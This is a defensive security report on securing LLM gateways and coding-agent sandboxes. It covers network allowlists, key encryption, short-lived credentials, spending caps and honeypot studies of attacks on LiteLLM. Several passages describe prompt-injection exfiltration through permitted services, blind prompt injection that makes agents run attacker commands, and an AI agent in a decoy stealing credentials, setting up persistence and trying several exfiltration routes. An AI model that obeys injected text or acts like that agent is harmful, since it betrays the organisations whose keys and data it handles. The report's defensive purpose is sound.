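Suppose the engineering team's coding agent works on a private JavaScript repository. It needs access to a model, a package registry and a code host, so a first allowlist might contain api.anthropic.com, registry.npmjs.org, github.com and api.github.com. Every service on this list accepts data from anyone with an account, so the list is less strict than it looks.

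An attacker can steal data through a permitted site if the agent can send data there and the attacker can read it. The agent doesn't need the company's credentials for this, because the injected instructions can include a key to the attacker's own account. Researchers have disclosed leaks that got past network limits of this kind.

| Need | First draft | Why it is an exit | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
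| Model | Anthropic's public address | It accepts text and files under any customer's key | The internal gateway, which accepts only its own virtual keys |
| Packages | The public npm registry | Anyone with an account can publish a package | An internal mirror that only serves downloads |
| Code | GitHub's public addresses | Anyone with an account can create a repository | An internal proxy limited to the team's repositories |

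The final allowlist has three internal names and no public ones. The public addresses move to the servers behind those names, where a hijacked agent can't choose the account or, in most cases, the type of request. If engineering switches from provider A to provider B, the administrator changes only the gateway's list, not the agents' lists. After its address rule failed, rig-research proposed a similar design in which agents may connect only to an internal LiteLLM gateway, which either runs outside the restricted zone or has a narrow list of its own.

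Each replacement can still leak data if the operator configures it badly. If the gateway downloads images from any address, the agent can put a secret in an image's address, and the gateway will send it out when it requests the image. Tools that run at the provider, such as web search, can also contact outside sites from the provider's network, so the gateway should block them for confidential work. If a permitted repository is public, the agent can expose a secret by pushing it there through the code proxy.

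Anthropic runs a proxy of the third kind for Claude Code's cloud sessions. It keeps the real GitHub credential outside the agent's machine and rejects API requests for repositories that the user hasn't attached to the session. It doesn't limit which branches the agent can change, so Anthropic advises users to set branch protection rules on GitHub.

Rules that cover whole families of addresses are the easiest way to undo these restrictions. Cursor, which makes a coding agent of the same name, stores screenshots from its cloud agents in one Amazon storage bucket. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* tells customers to permit that exact address rather than every bucket in the region, because a hijacked agent could use the wider rule to send data out. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions is broader, permitting all of amazonaws.com and googleapis.com and all of Cloudflare's storage addresses.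 These rules help software builds fetch files from cloud storage, but anyone can rent space at those addresses.

### Broken tasks and maintenance

Strict network rules block useful work as well as theft. rig-research's *Agent runtime installs* (2026) found that a planned rule blocking the npm registry would break every task on a repository with JavaScript dependencies. The team instead chose rules by domain name that allowed three package registries, GitHub and Anthropic. These rules relied on a preview feature, which the team judged acceptable because it was running only two agents. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error, and provides a ready-made list of about 70. GitHub's *Network Permissions* groups domains by programming language, so an operator can allow everything Node.js needs with one entry. Such groups reduce maintenance but allow many sites that a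 given project never uses.

Working around a sandbox restriction can be more dangerous than the failure it fixes. Docker and most database drivers don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. The documented fix is to exclude the command from the sandbox, which removes its network and file limits. If a developer excludes a script that the agent can edit, the agent can run any code outside the sandbox. An internal package mirror takes more work to run than an exclusion, but it solves the problem without removing those limits.

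Installing dependencies before the agent starts also avoids many failures. Codex's cloud version runs setup with full internet access, then turns access off for the agent. It also removes the environment's secrets before the agent starts, so the agent can't leak them. However, a malicious package installed during setup has access to both the secrets and the open network, so the organisation still has to check its dependencies.

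### What the agent products restrict

Claude Code and Codex have similar proxies but very different starting points. The table compares how they run commands on a developer's machine. The Codex details come from OpenAI's mid-2026 documentation.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Sandbox off | Sandbox on, with no network access for commands |
| After the user turns on the sandbox or network access | The allowlist starts empty, and each new site needs approval | Commands can reach any site unless the user also turns on the filtering proxy |
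| Permitted names that lead to a company's private network | Connects | Refuses by default |
| Connections outside these rules | The built-in web fetcher, external tool servers and hooks | App connectors, external tool servers and browser tools |
| Central control | Administrators can lock the list of sites | Administrators can make their own list the only one |

Willison called it sensible that Codex leaves network access off by default and offers an allowlist. But a user who turns access on to fix one failed installation may open it to every destination. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that also gives commands full network access by default once a user enables networking. OpenAI advises adding domain rules in most cases.

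In Claude Code's auto mode, the model lists the sites that a command needs and a second model decides whether to permit them for that command. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* records that this mode is now the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It spares users many prompts, but an attacker who fools both models can get past the restriction, and Willison sees the same weakness in filters. An organisation that wants a fixed boundary can set a strict allowlist, and Claude Code then refuses every other site without asking anyone. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, and the model can ask to retry a failed command outside it, so the organisation should turn off both fallbacks.

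The cloud versions also differ. Codex's agent starts with no internet access, while a new Claude Code environment starts with the broad default list, which the user can remove by clearing a checkbox. Cursor's cloud agents can reach the whole internet unless someone restricts them. Even in the strictest mode, they can reach code-hosting services, where an attacker may have an account. GitHub's firewall limits Copilot to a recommended list by default, but it covers only programs the agent starts through its command line, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

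An organisation that uses several of these products can run each agent inside a container or virtual machine whose only route out is the organisation's own proxy, so that it doesn't depend on each product's separate settings. This boundary also covers the web fetcher, hooks and local tool servers that Claude Code's sandbox leaves out. It doesn't cover connections that begin on a vendor's servers, such as hosted connectors and web search, so an administrator has to restrict those in each product.

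## Design: encrypting provider keys and controlling their use

Network rules can't protect a provider key that somebody copies from the gateway's database or a misplaced backup, but encryption can, as long as the thief doesn't also get the means to decrypt it. If the gateway keeps the decryption key on the same disk as the encrypted provider keys, anyone who copies that disk gets both. Most of the design work therefore goes into deciding where to keep the decryption key and who can use it.

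### Envelope encryption

Envelope encryption uses two keys. A data key, D, encrypts the provider key, and a master key, M, encrypts D. M stays in a key-management service, a separate system that encrypts and decrypts for programs on its access list but doesn't hand out M itself. (M is unrelated to LiteLLM's "master key", which is an administrator credential.) Portkey's *KMS Integration* documents the sequence for a commercial gateway that uses Amazon's service:

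1. The gateway asks the service for a data key. The service generates D and returns two versions of it, one readable and one encrypted under M.
2. The gateway encrypts the provider key with the readable D and stores the result beside the encrypted D. It should then erase the readable D.
3. When the gateway needs the provider key, it sends the encrypted D to the service. The service checks that the gateway has permission, decrypts D and returns it.
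4. The gateway decrypts the provider key with D and attaches it to the call.

The service never receives the provider key, and the database stores it only in encrypted form. To replace M, an administrator only has to re-encrypt D. The service can also log every request to decrypt D, and an administrator can cut off a compromised gateway by withdrawing its permission. But a gateway that contacted the service for every model call would be slower and would fail whenever the service was down, so it makes sense for the gateway to keep D or the provider key in memory for a while. Until that copy expires, the gateway can still use the provider key even if its permission has been withdrawn.

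Portkey's customers create M in their own AWS account and give Portkey's account permission to use it. Portkey can decrypt the provider keys while it has that permission, so the arrangement protects customers more from someone who copies Portkey's storage than from Portkey itself. If a customer withdraws the permission, the stored copies become unreadable, but any provider key already decrypted keeps working until the customer revokes it at the provider. OpenAI offers the same two-key arrangement for the customer content it stores.

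Losing M is as serious as leaking it. AWS warns users of its AgentCore gateway, which connects agents to tools, that they will lose access to the encrypted data if they disable or delete M, so few people should have permission to delete it.

LiteLLM's built-in encryption has only one layer. According to a LiteLLM security FAQ from late 2025, the gateway derives its encryption key from a secret called the salt key, which it reads from an environment variable. If the operator hasn't set a salt key, the gateway uses its administrator credential instead. The cipher is strong, but anyone who reads the salt key once can decrypt every copy of the database, old or new, on their own machine. With a key-management service, the thief would have to ask the service to decrypt D, under an identity that administrators can monitor and block. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* also warns that stored credentials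 can't be migrated to a new salt key, so an operator who replaces a leaked one has to enter them all again.

### What a thief gets from each place

Someone who steals a copy of the database gets the encrypted provider key and, with envelope encryption, the encrypted D, but can't use either without access to M. The rest of the database may be readable, though. According to the FAQ, LiteLLM stored request logs and team records as plain text, as well as cached prompts and answers. It keeps virtual keys only as hashes, which the gateway can use to recognise a key but a thief can't use to recover it. If a gateway stored virtual keys in readable form, the thief could use those too.

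Encryption also fails if the thief can guess the encryption key. LiteLLM's documentation and tutorials used to show an example administrator credential. If a gateway kept that example and had no salt key, LiteLLM also used the credential to encrypt the provider keys, so anyone with a copy of the database could read them. LiteLLM now won't start if the administrator credential is set to that example.

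A database backup includes the provider keys stored at the time, which may still work. A backup of the whole machine may also include the settings file with the encryption key, which makes the encryption worthless. Changing the encryption key does not re-encrypt existing backups. LiteLLM tells operators to back up the database before re-encrypting it, and the old key can still decrypt that backup. If the operator is changing the key because it leaked, they should also replace the provider keys and delete the backup once the new setup works.

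The simplest deployments keep the provider keys in the process environment, the set of variables that a program receives when it starts. A LiteLLM deployment with an encrypted database typically keeps the encryption key and the database password there instead, which together give access to the provider keys. The intruder in Microsoft's LiteLLM case took the database address and login from the environment and copied the tables. With envelope encryption, the environment should contain no decryption key, but it may still contain cloud credentials with permission to use M, unless the gateway gets those from the metadata service.

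An intruder who can run code inside the gateway can access everything the gateway can. The intruder can read provider keys from memory or ask the key-management service to decrypt D, and the service cannot distinguish that request from a normal one. The intruder can also capture keys before the software encrypts them. In another of the intrusions Microsoft investigated, malicious code in a document-search system recorded provider keys as users entered them.

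### Redirected upstream addresses

An attacker with administrator access can obtain a decrypted key without running any code in the gateway. They can change a provider's address in the gateway's settings to that of their own server. The gateway then decrypts the provider's key as usual, attaches it to the next call and sends both to the attacker. The key-management service's log shows only a routine request from an authorised gateway.

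Attackers have tried a version of this with an automated tool. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports 2,721 requests to the company's LiteLLM honeypots from 21 internet addresses between April 7 and June 1, 2026. In all but 17, attackers misused a function for testing a new model's settings to try to make the gateway send its own administrator credential to one of two collection servers. In 16 of the others, they tried the older form of the flaw, mostly to reach the metadata service, and in the remaining one they tried to save a changed address in the gateway's settings.

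Zenity Labs repeated the main attack on a real LiteLLM server in its lab. The server sent out its administrator credential and reported that the test had succeeded. An attacker could then use that credential to redirect the provider keys. The attack worked only if the gateway had no administrator credential or still used the published example, so in effect anyone who could reach the server was already its administrator. Honeypots contain nothing real to steal, so these figures measure attempts rather than thefts.

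LiteLLM had fixed the older form in 2024, but the fix checked for a caller-supplied address in only one part of the request. Zenity Labs found that a release from late April 2026 rejects the requests for the gateway's secrets. Administrators can still change addresses after such a patch, which operators need to do when they add a provider or move to another region. A stolen administrator account therefore remains a way to get the provider keys, however well the organisation protects M.

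The best solution is to tie each provider key to the address it is sent to. The gateway can do this when an administrator first enters the key, and erase the stored key if anyone changes the address. A legitimate administrator can then enter the key again, but a thief who has only taken over the account doesn't have it. Encryption can also protect this link from someone who edits the database directly. Many ciphers accept extra data that must be identical at encryption and decryption. If the gateway uses the address as that data, decryption fails when the address changes.

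A firewall with an allowlist also stops a redirected call, and Zenity Labs recommends one. It protects against a malicious administrator only if the administrator can't also change its rules, so different people should control the gateway's settings and its network rules.

Separating administration from model traffic makes the first step harder. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* recommends few administrators, individual accounts and a log of administrative changes. By default, LiteLLM's dashboard also accepts a shared login stored in the process environment. Anyone who has read the environment can use that login until somebody changes it, and the log can't show which person used it. LiteLLM advises turning this login off, but the administrator credential still works for requests sent by programs. Operators therefore still have to protect the credential and block access to the management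 functions from the applications' network.

Some providers let clients authenticate without sending a reusable secret. Redpanda's gateway, for example, uses Amazon's standard request signing for Bedrock. The gateway keeps a secret and uses it to sign each request. An attacker who redirected a call would get the prompt and a signature for that one request, but not the secret.

### Four ways to supply the key

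The table compares what an attacker gains in each of four arrangements. It covers only credentials, because an attacker who runs code in the gateway or redirects its calls can read prompts in all four.

| Arrangement | From the gateway's environment | From running code in the gateway | From changing the upstream address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider key in an environment variable | The key | The key | The key |
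| Provider key fetched from a secret store and held in memory | No provider key, but perhaps the login for the store | The key | The key |
| Credential injection by a separate process | No provider key | Use of the key until responders remove the intruder, but no copy | No key, if the injecting process adds it only for fixed addresses |
| Short-lived credentials through workload identity | No permanent key | Short-lived tokens, with new ones until responders remove the intruder | A token that expires within minutes or hours |

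Environment variables are the easiest way to supply provider keys, and Google recommends them for getting started with its Gemini API. For production it recommends a secret store, a service that releases secrets to authorised programs. Microsoft gives the same advice for gateways. The store keeps provider keys out of settings files and gives operators one place to replace them. But most of the protection is lost if a start-up script copies the key from the store into an environment variable.

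Credential injection moves the key out of the gateway's main process and into a separate process, the injector. The gateway sends calls to the injector without the key. The injector checks each call's destination against a fixed list, adds the key and forwards the call. It should also remove the key from any response that repeats it, such as an error message.

Keeping provider keys in a separate injector helps because most of the code an attacker might exploit is in the gateway's main process, which translates formats, writes logs and may run a dashboard. The injector can be small enough for someone to review in full. It needs its own user account or machine, because a program with the same rights might be able to read its memory. An intruder in the gateway can still run up a bill by sending calls through the injector, but can't copy the key and keep using it after responders shut them out.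 A rate limit in the injector still applies even if the intruder controls the gateway.

The gateway injects provider keys for the applications that use it. An organisation can add a second injector between a coding agent and the gateway, so that the agent doesn't hold its virtual key either. Anthropic's proxy for GitHub credentials works this way, and researchers have tested the design with agents.

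### Which providers accept short-lived credentials

Workload identity lets a program prove what it is without a stored secret. The platform that runs the gateway, such as a cloud service, issues a signed token that identifies the gateway. The gateway sends this token to the model provider, which checks it against rules the customer has set up and returns a short-lived access token. The gateway repeats the exchange before the access token expires.

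Anthropic's version of workload identity federation became generally available on June 17, 2026, and covers every part of its API, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* lists token lifetimes from one minute to 24 hours. The default is one hour, and ten minutes is the value suggested on the setup page. By default, the gateway can exchange most signed identity tokens only once, so a thief who copies one afterwards can't exchange it again. During a migration, a gateway can go on using an old permanent key unnoticed, because Anthropic's client libraries use a permanent key instead of workload identity if one is in the environment. Anthropic tells customers to remove the old key from every environment and then delete it.

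*Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange for OpenAI's API and a beta version for Codex. Customers can give the resulting token fewer permissions than the account behind it. OpenAI also offers a certificate-based version, in which the gateway must present a client certificate with the access token on each call. The certificate's private key never leaves the gateway, so a thief who intercepts only the token can't use it.

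For Amazon Bedrock, AWS's *API keys* recommends short-term keys in production and long-term keys only for exploration. The short-term keys last up to 12 hours and have the same permissions as the identity that created them. According to AWS, its audit log records the calls made with these keys but not their creation, because programs generate them locally. Microsoft recommends tokens from its identity service, Entra ID, for production use of its Foundry model platform. It also lets administrators turn off key-based access for a whole group of services, which prevents a team from creating a permanent key for convenience.

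Google's advice on authentication depends on the product. For Gemini on Google Cloud's Agent Platform, *Configure application default credentials* recommends API keys for testing and the platform's own credentials for production. Google's guide to the separate Gemini API covers only API keys. Newer keys are tied to a service account, which is an identity for a program, and Google said it would reject the older type from September 2026. The new keys are easier to restrict, but a stolen one works until somebody disables it.

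By the end of 2026 an organisation could call models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google without a permanent key, provided it used Google Cloud for Gemini. Its gateway software must also support this. According to agentgateway's *GCP backend authentication*, that open-source gateway can reach Google Cloud with either its platform identity or a permanent key file. Redpanda's gateway stores a permanent service account key for Google Cloud.

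Workload identity moves some of the risk to the identity provider, since whoever controls it can issue tokens that the model company will accept. Similarly, if a rule accepts any code repository in the organisation, someone who controls the least protected one can obtain a token for calling the model. OpenAI advises using exact matches rather than broad patterns.

### Scoping, rotation and revocation

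Scoping a key means limiting what it can do and where it works. Google, for instance, lets customers restrict a key to particular IP addresses. If an attacker redirects a gateway's requests to their own server and receives such a key, the key won't work from that server, but it will work for an intruder on the gateway machine.

Each key should be restricted to specific services, because an unrestricted key may also give access to services the provider adds later. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* describes how this happened at Google. Developers had published keys for services such as Maps, where publishing keys was normal, and some of those keys silently gained access to the Gemini API. Google now rejects unrestricted keys for Gemini.

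The October attack on LiteLLM also involved a credential with far too many rights. An internal agent system needed to propose code changes on GitHub, but Wang explains that its token came from the organisation owner's account and had no added limits.

Rotation replaces a key on a schedule, so that forgotten copies in backups and old laptops stop working, but it does little against a thief who acts quickly. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious LiteLLM release. A key replaced every 90 days would still have been valid in most cases.

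Operators also put off rotation because it can break things. Before version 1.112.0, LiteLLM's function for changing the administrator credential made every stored provider key unreadable if the operator had also set a salt key. MLflow, an open-source platform that includes a gateway, documents a safer way to rotate provider keys. The operator adds the new key as a second connection, moves traffic to it, checks that everything works and only then deletes the old one.

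That order is right for routine rotation but can be expensive after a theft, because the thief can keep spending during the checks. Google's checklist for leaked keys also says to confirm that the new key works before disabling the old one. An organisation that keeps a tested spare key for each provider in its secret store can switch to the spare and revoke the stolen key within minutes.

Deleting a leaked key from a public page doesn't revoke it. LiteLLM's staff quickly removed the file that had exposed their key on May 27, 2026, and marked the key for revocation, but it still worked 136 days later, when the intruder used it on October 10. A leak incident should stay open until someone has tested each exposed key and confirmed that it no longer works.

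### How much a stolen key can cost

A spending cap and fast revocation each limit the bill from a stolen provider key. If C is the amount left under the cap, r is the thief's spending rate and t is the time from the first misuse until the key stops working, then:

*loss ≤ min(C, r × t)*

Suppose $10,000 is left under the cap and the thief spends $4,200 an hour, roughly the rate in the cases where charges passed $100,000 in a day.

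| Situation | r × t | Most the thief can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap, key revoked after 1 hour | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| Hard cap, key revoked after 10 hours | $42,000 | $10,000 |
| Cap based on spending data that is an hour late, key revoked after 10 hours | $42,000 | $14,200 |
| Alert only, key revoked after 10 hours | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| No cap, 10-minute token that the thief can't renew | $700 | $700 |

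The third row is higher than the second because the thief can spend for another hour after reaching the cap. In general, a delay of d adds r × d to C. Alerts such as Google's billing notifications reduce the loss only if they lead to the key being revoked sooner, which at night requires a person on call or a program that disables the key automatically.

Short-lived credentials reduce t even if nobody notices the theft, but the size of the reduction depends on their lifetime. A Bedrock key with its full 12 hours left could cost $50,400 at the same rate without a cap. If the thief still has access to the gateway and can obtain new tokens, t lasts until responders remove that access. A rate limit at the provider reduces r instead. With a limit of $500 an hour, ten hours of use would cost at most $5,000.

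For a stolen provider key, C is the cap set at the provider, not one in the gateway. Gateway caps can also miss some calls. Redpanda's gateway enforces hard caps per agent or per provider, but only its per-provider caps cover people who call the gateway without an agent.

If each team has its own key and hard cap, a thief who uses up one cap cuts off only that team, although the possible losses add up if a thief takes several keys. The formula covers only the bill for model use, not the value of any data that the key lets a thief read.

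Most caps are monthly, so a thief can spend up to the cap again each month until the key is revoked. If a provider key with a $10,000 monthly cap had been stolen on May 27 and remained valid until October 10, as LiteLLM's leaked credential did, the thief could have spent up to $60,000 across six calendar months.

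## Scans and honeypots: how exposed gateways are found and attacked

Attackers can find gateways without scanning the internet themselves. Shodan, a public search engine, indexes servers that are reachable from the internet and can list those running a particular product. In February 2026, Wiz took a list of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways from Shodan and checked whether they accepted the example master key in LiteLLM's setup guide. That key gives administrator access, including to every provider key on the server. Shriki reported in September that 9.6% of the gateways accepted the example key or required no login.

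*Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports 294 gateways that accepted the example master key. In 103 of them, the operator had kept the example. In the other 191, nobody had set a master key, so any value would have worked. LiteLLM's login checks turn on only when a master key is set. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without one still started and gave every caller administrator rights, so an operator who forgot to set it might not notice. Setting a long random key fixes the problem without an upgrade.

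The 9.6% rate applies only to gateways on the public internet in February. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000, but most appeared to be honeypots or test systems, so nobody has a current rate. Some of the February servers may also have been honeypots, which are usually left open on purpose and would make the rate among real gateways look higher than it was.

### Flaws in the gateway software

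Wiz used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source code for places where the gateway runs or forwards user-supplied input, to find out how far an intruder could get from an open gateway. The table includes the unsafe default from the scan.

| Class of flaw | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | LiteLLM's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass for connected tools | A network connection to the gateway | Use of tools such as databases and code repositories | A patch |
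| Administrator rights without a login | A connection to a gateway with no master key | Every provider key and setting | A patch |
| Execution of administrator-supplied code | The master key | Control of the gateway's container | A patch |
| Forwarding to unchecked addresses | The master key | The machine's cloud credentials | No patch, because LiteLLM doesn't consider it a vulnerability |

The authentication bypass is the most serious flaw for a carefully run gateway, because a strong master key doesn't stop it. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its separate login check for these tools let in callers with invalid credentials. They could then use any tool the organisation had made available to all users. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added it to its list of known exploited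 flaws.

Wiz and LiteLLM disagree about how serious the code-execution flaw is. Administrators could write their own content filters, and the gateway ran that code with full rights inside its container. Wiz stresses the full rights, while LiteLLM rates the severity low, at 2.1 out of 10, because the attacker must already be an administrator. LiteLLM's rating makes sense for a gateway with a secret master key, but on the 294 open gateways anyone who could connect was an administrator.

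The forwarding feature lets an administrator create a route to any address, including internal ones. In a test, Wiz used it to get cloud credentials from the metadata service. Amazon's newer version of that service doesn't prevent this, because the administrator can also add the headers it requires. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using the method against a real deployment. LiteLLM treats administrators as trusted, and its security policy also excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake such as a missing master key. An operator who wants protection from a stolen administrator account therefore has to add it outside the gateway.

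Attackers needed only an ordinary account to exploit two more flaws, which the security company Check Point disclosed in October. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that one was a missing permission check that could let any user take over the gateway. The other was a server-side request forgery that could expose provider keys. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9. Until an operator installed that version, the limits on a team's virtual key gave little protection against a malicious insider or someone who had stolen the key.

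### What attackers did in Wiz's honeypots

Unlike a list of flaws, decoys can show which flaws attackers use and what they want. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys that imitated LiteLLM and other AI software, including Ollama (which runs models on the owner's machine) and several tools for building agents. Wiz doesn't say how many decoys it ran or how many attacks they recorded, so the study is better evidence of attackers' methods than of how common those methods are.

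Some intruders read the master key from the running gateway's memory because it wasn't in any file on disk. This required detailed knowledge of LiteLLM's code. On decoys that accepted the example key, attackers asked the model to name itself. Wiz thinks they wanted to know which provider was behind the gateway before deciding whether to steal the key, run up charges or move on.

Other attackers wanted the machine's computing power and used a flaw in LiteLLM's function for testing tool connections to install a cryptocurrency miner. The connection test still appeared to succeed, and the attackers deleted the installation files, leaving little for an investigator to find. On another decoy, an intruder hid a miner in a folder with the same name as Claude Code's settings folder.

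Wiz also recorded what it calls blind prompt injection, in which the attacker can't see the agent's reply. The injected text makes the agent run a command that looks up a name in the attacker's domain, so the attacker can see that the command ran. The attacker then has the machine download further instructions from Pastebin, a public text-sharing site. Wiz hadn't captured the prompts, so it inferred the injected text from the commands that ran. A closed network with no DNS lookup of its own would have stopped both the signal and the download, even if the model had followed the injected text.

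Operators also need to patch quickly. Wiz found that attackers often start exploiting a flaw as soon as the fix appears in a project's public code, before the flaw has an official number. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers exploited a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. They also used exposed model servers to run their own attack agents against other organisations. The server's owner then pays for the attackers' usage, and the attack traffic may appear to come from the owner.

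### ARTEX and Amazon's honeypots

ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI agents to break into computer systems. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that the user states a goal in ordinary language and the agents carry it out with little further help. ARTEX has no model of its own and calls outside ones, most often cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI found that some intrusions took less than three hours to go from first targeting to privileged access.

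The developer released ARTEX in the summer of 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026) reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and later removed the code from GitHub. Its use continued because other people had already copied and modified it. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the program, of which 1,608 were running and publicly reachable at the time.

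Those attackers often left their own systems exposed, as the owners of the open gateways had. ARTEX's control page was on the public internet by default, and McCarthy and Ramati found that many operators had never restricted access or changed the default password. They also warn against treating ARTEX attacks as one campaign, since many unrelated groups use the program. One operator sent requests to a single target from more than 220 internet addresses, so blocking addresses one at a time would have done little to stop the requests.

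Amazon has direct evidence that ARTEX users were looking for keys in gateways. On the company's security blog, CJ Moses reports that MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of decoys, received requests from ARTEX agents between October 3 and November 5, 2026. The requests contained operating memory from criminal campaigns, which is the information the agents carry from one step to the next. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the agents were searching for API keys from publicly reachable LiteLLM servers and from Dify, a tool for building AI applications. The records don't show how many keys the attackers got from real organisations.

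In December, Amazon published figures for all attacks on AI software that its decoys had recorded. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) names model gateways among the targets and reports that attempts to exploit known flaws rose from about 680,000 to 6.2 million a quarter. The Taiwanese news report *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) places the rise between the first and third quarters of 2026.

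The risk to any one gateway didn't necessarily grow ninefold. A single automated tool can make thousands of attempts, and the count would also rise if Amazon added decoys that imitate AI software or learned to recognise more flaws. The trade publication Capacity reports that MadPot records about 750 million interactions a day. At that rate, 6.2 million attempts would be less than a hundredth of one percent of a quarter's total.

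Attack totals from different honeypots aren't comparable. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that the research firm GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Zenity counted nearly 10,000 attack attempts. A session can include many requests, and each company decides for itself what counts as an attack.

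Honeypots are easy to find and enter, so they mostly attract people or programs that attack whatever they come across. Someone who has chosen one company and studied its staff has no reason to visit a decoy. Public scans and honeypot studies also don't cover gateways on private networks with separate keys for each team and a short allowlist. They therefore can't show how often attackers break into such gateways, and the 5% yearly chance in the earlier worked example remains an assumption. Microsoft has investigated a break-in at a real gateway.

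Wiz, Check Point, Zenity and Amazon all sell security products or services, and Wiz's honeypot study ends with a list of its own products. This is a reason to be cautious about dramatic totals in their reports and about which attacks they choose to publicise. The LiteLLM flaws themselves are well established, since LiteLLM patched most of them and CISA independently listed the authentication bypass.

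### How quickly thieves use stolen credentials

In the canary experiment, hrbrmstr put AWS credentials in the decoys' settings files as bait for programs that search web servers for carelessly published secrets. The credentials' access policy blocked every attempt to call a model.

Between August 29 and September 3, 2026, a thief used six machines rented from Google Cloud to steal 53 sets of credentials, according to the article's summary (its main text says 52). The thief's program requested files in which Claude, Cursor and other AI tools keep their keys. It posed as dozens of visitors, including the web crawlers of well-known AI companies, probably to get past rules that trust those names.

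On August 29, about ten seconds after one of the thefts, the program made 19 calls to the cheapest text model in Amazon's Nova family on Bedrock. On September 3, another machine made one such call, again ten seconds after a theft. Amazon refused all 20. The article's summary gives the ten-second figure for every theft, but the article details the timing of only these two. hrbrmstr can't tell whether one person or several were behind them. The choice of model suggests that the thief was testing the credentials, perhaps to resell them, although hrbrmstr also considers direct use and reconnaissance possible.

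Another experiment gave similar results, though the attackers were slower. CyberDesserts' *What happens to AWS credentials exposed on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes five days in May during which six apparently independent operators took decoy AWS credentials and first tested them 30 to 105 seconds later. Both experiments used AWS credentials, so the timings may differ for OpenAI or Anthropic keys, but a program can test those just as easily.

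Amazon also recorded what an AI agent did after its first test. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes Amazon's decoy, a tool server with a fake tool that returned cloud credentials. The agent identified that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, and within ten seconds it had tried the credentials and opened a second connection. It then created scheduled jobs to preserve its access and listed storage, user accounts and other cloud resources. According to 林, it also tried to get API keys for Bedrock and tried five ways of moving data out, switching whenever one failed. This was a single case that Amazon chose to publish, so it shows what such an agent can do but not what is typical.

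| Stage | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit for AI software reaches a new decoy | Median of 107 minutes in 2026, fastest 87 seconds | Amazon's decoys, reported by 林 |
| A thief first tries stolen AWS credentials | About 10 seconds on two occasions | hrbrmstr |
| A thief first tries stolen AWS credentials | 30 to 105 seconds in six cases | CyberDesserts |
| An agent completes 94 actions | 12.7 minutes | One Amazon decoy, reported by Faisal |

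The median in the first row was 19.5 hours in 2024. AWS had earlier reported that its new decoys in general were discovered after about 90 seconds and first attacked after about three minutes. Attacks aimed at AI software therefore seem to arrive later than ordinary ones, but the gap is closing. An operator who puts a gateway online with the example key, planning to change it a few hours later, may be attacked before then.

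### Limits to set before a theft

A person can't revoke a key within ten seconds of its theft. If an alarm went off at the first use and the engineer on call revoked the key 15 minutes later, which would be a good response at night, an agent working at the speed Amazon recorded would already have finished its 94 actions. If it had also created new accounts or scheduled jobs, revoking the key wouldn't remove them.

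Revocation still reduces the bill. At the $4,200 an hour in the earlier cost example, a thief could spend only $1,050 in those 15 minutes. But an intruder can copy valuable data within minutes, and revocation doesn't bring it back.

The organisation therefore has to decide what a stolen key can do before anyone steals it. In both Bedrock tests, the calls came from the machine that had taken the credentials. If the credentials had worked only from the gateway's own address, the calls would have failed even without the canary's access policy. Limiting each credential to the models the gateway needs would also stop many simple tests. The most important rights to remove from the gateway machine's cloud identity are those to create accounts, keys and scheduled jobs, because an intruder can use them to get back in. Spending caps and short-lived tokens limit the loss if these restrictions fail,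 but an attacker who uses a ten-minute token within ten seconds of stealing it will usually still get in.

An operator can put a canary credential beside the real ones and have a program revoke the real keys when somebody uses the canary. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 of the company's runs in an AWS environment, in most of them within five minutes. Tracebit sells canaries and designed the test, so canaries may work less well in a customer's own system. An agent could also use a real key several times in those five minutes, so a canary can't replace limits on the key.

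Some thefts leave no trace in the gateway's logs because the thief calls the provider directly. Application Security Standards recommends watching the provider's own usage records for unfamiliar addresses, unusual models and sudden spending. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) adds signs of an AI-run attack, such as requests that change rapidly after each failure and newly found credentials that are used immediately. A program can check for these signs continuously and disable a key without waiting for a person.

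An intruder could deliberately trigger automatic revocation to cut off every team from its models. The operator can reduce that risk by placing a separate canary with each team's keys, so that an alarm disables only that team's access while an engineer investigates.

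## Incident reports: compromised gateways and stolen keys

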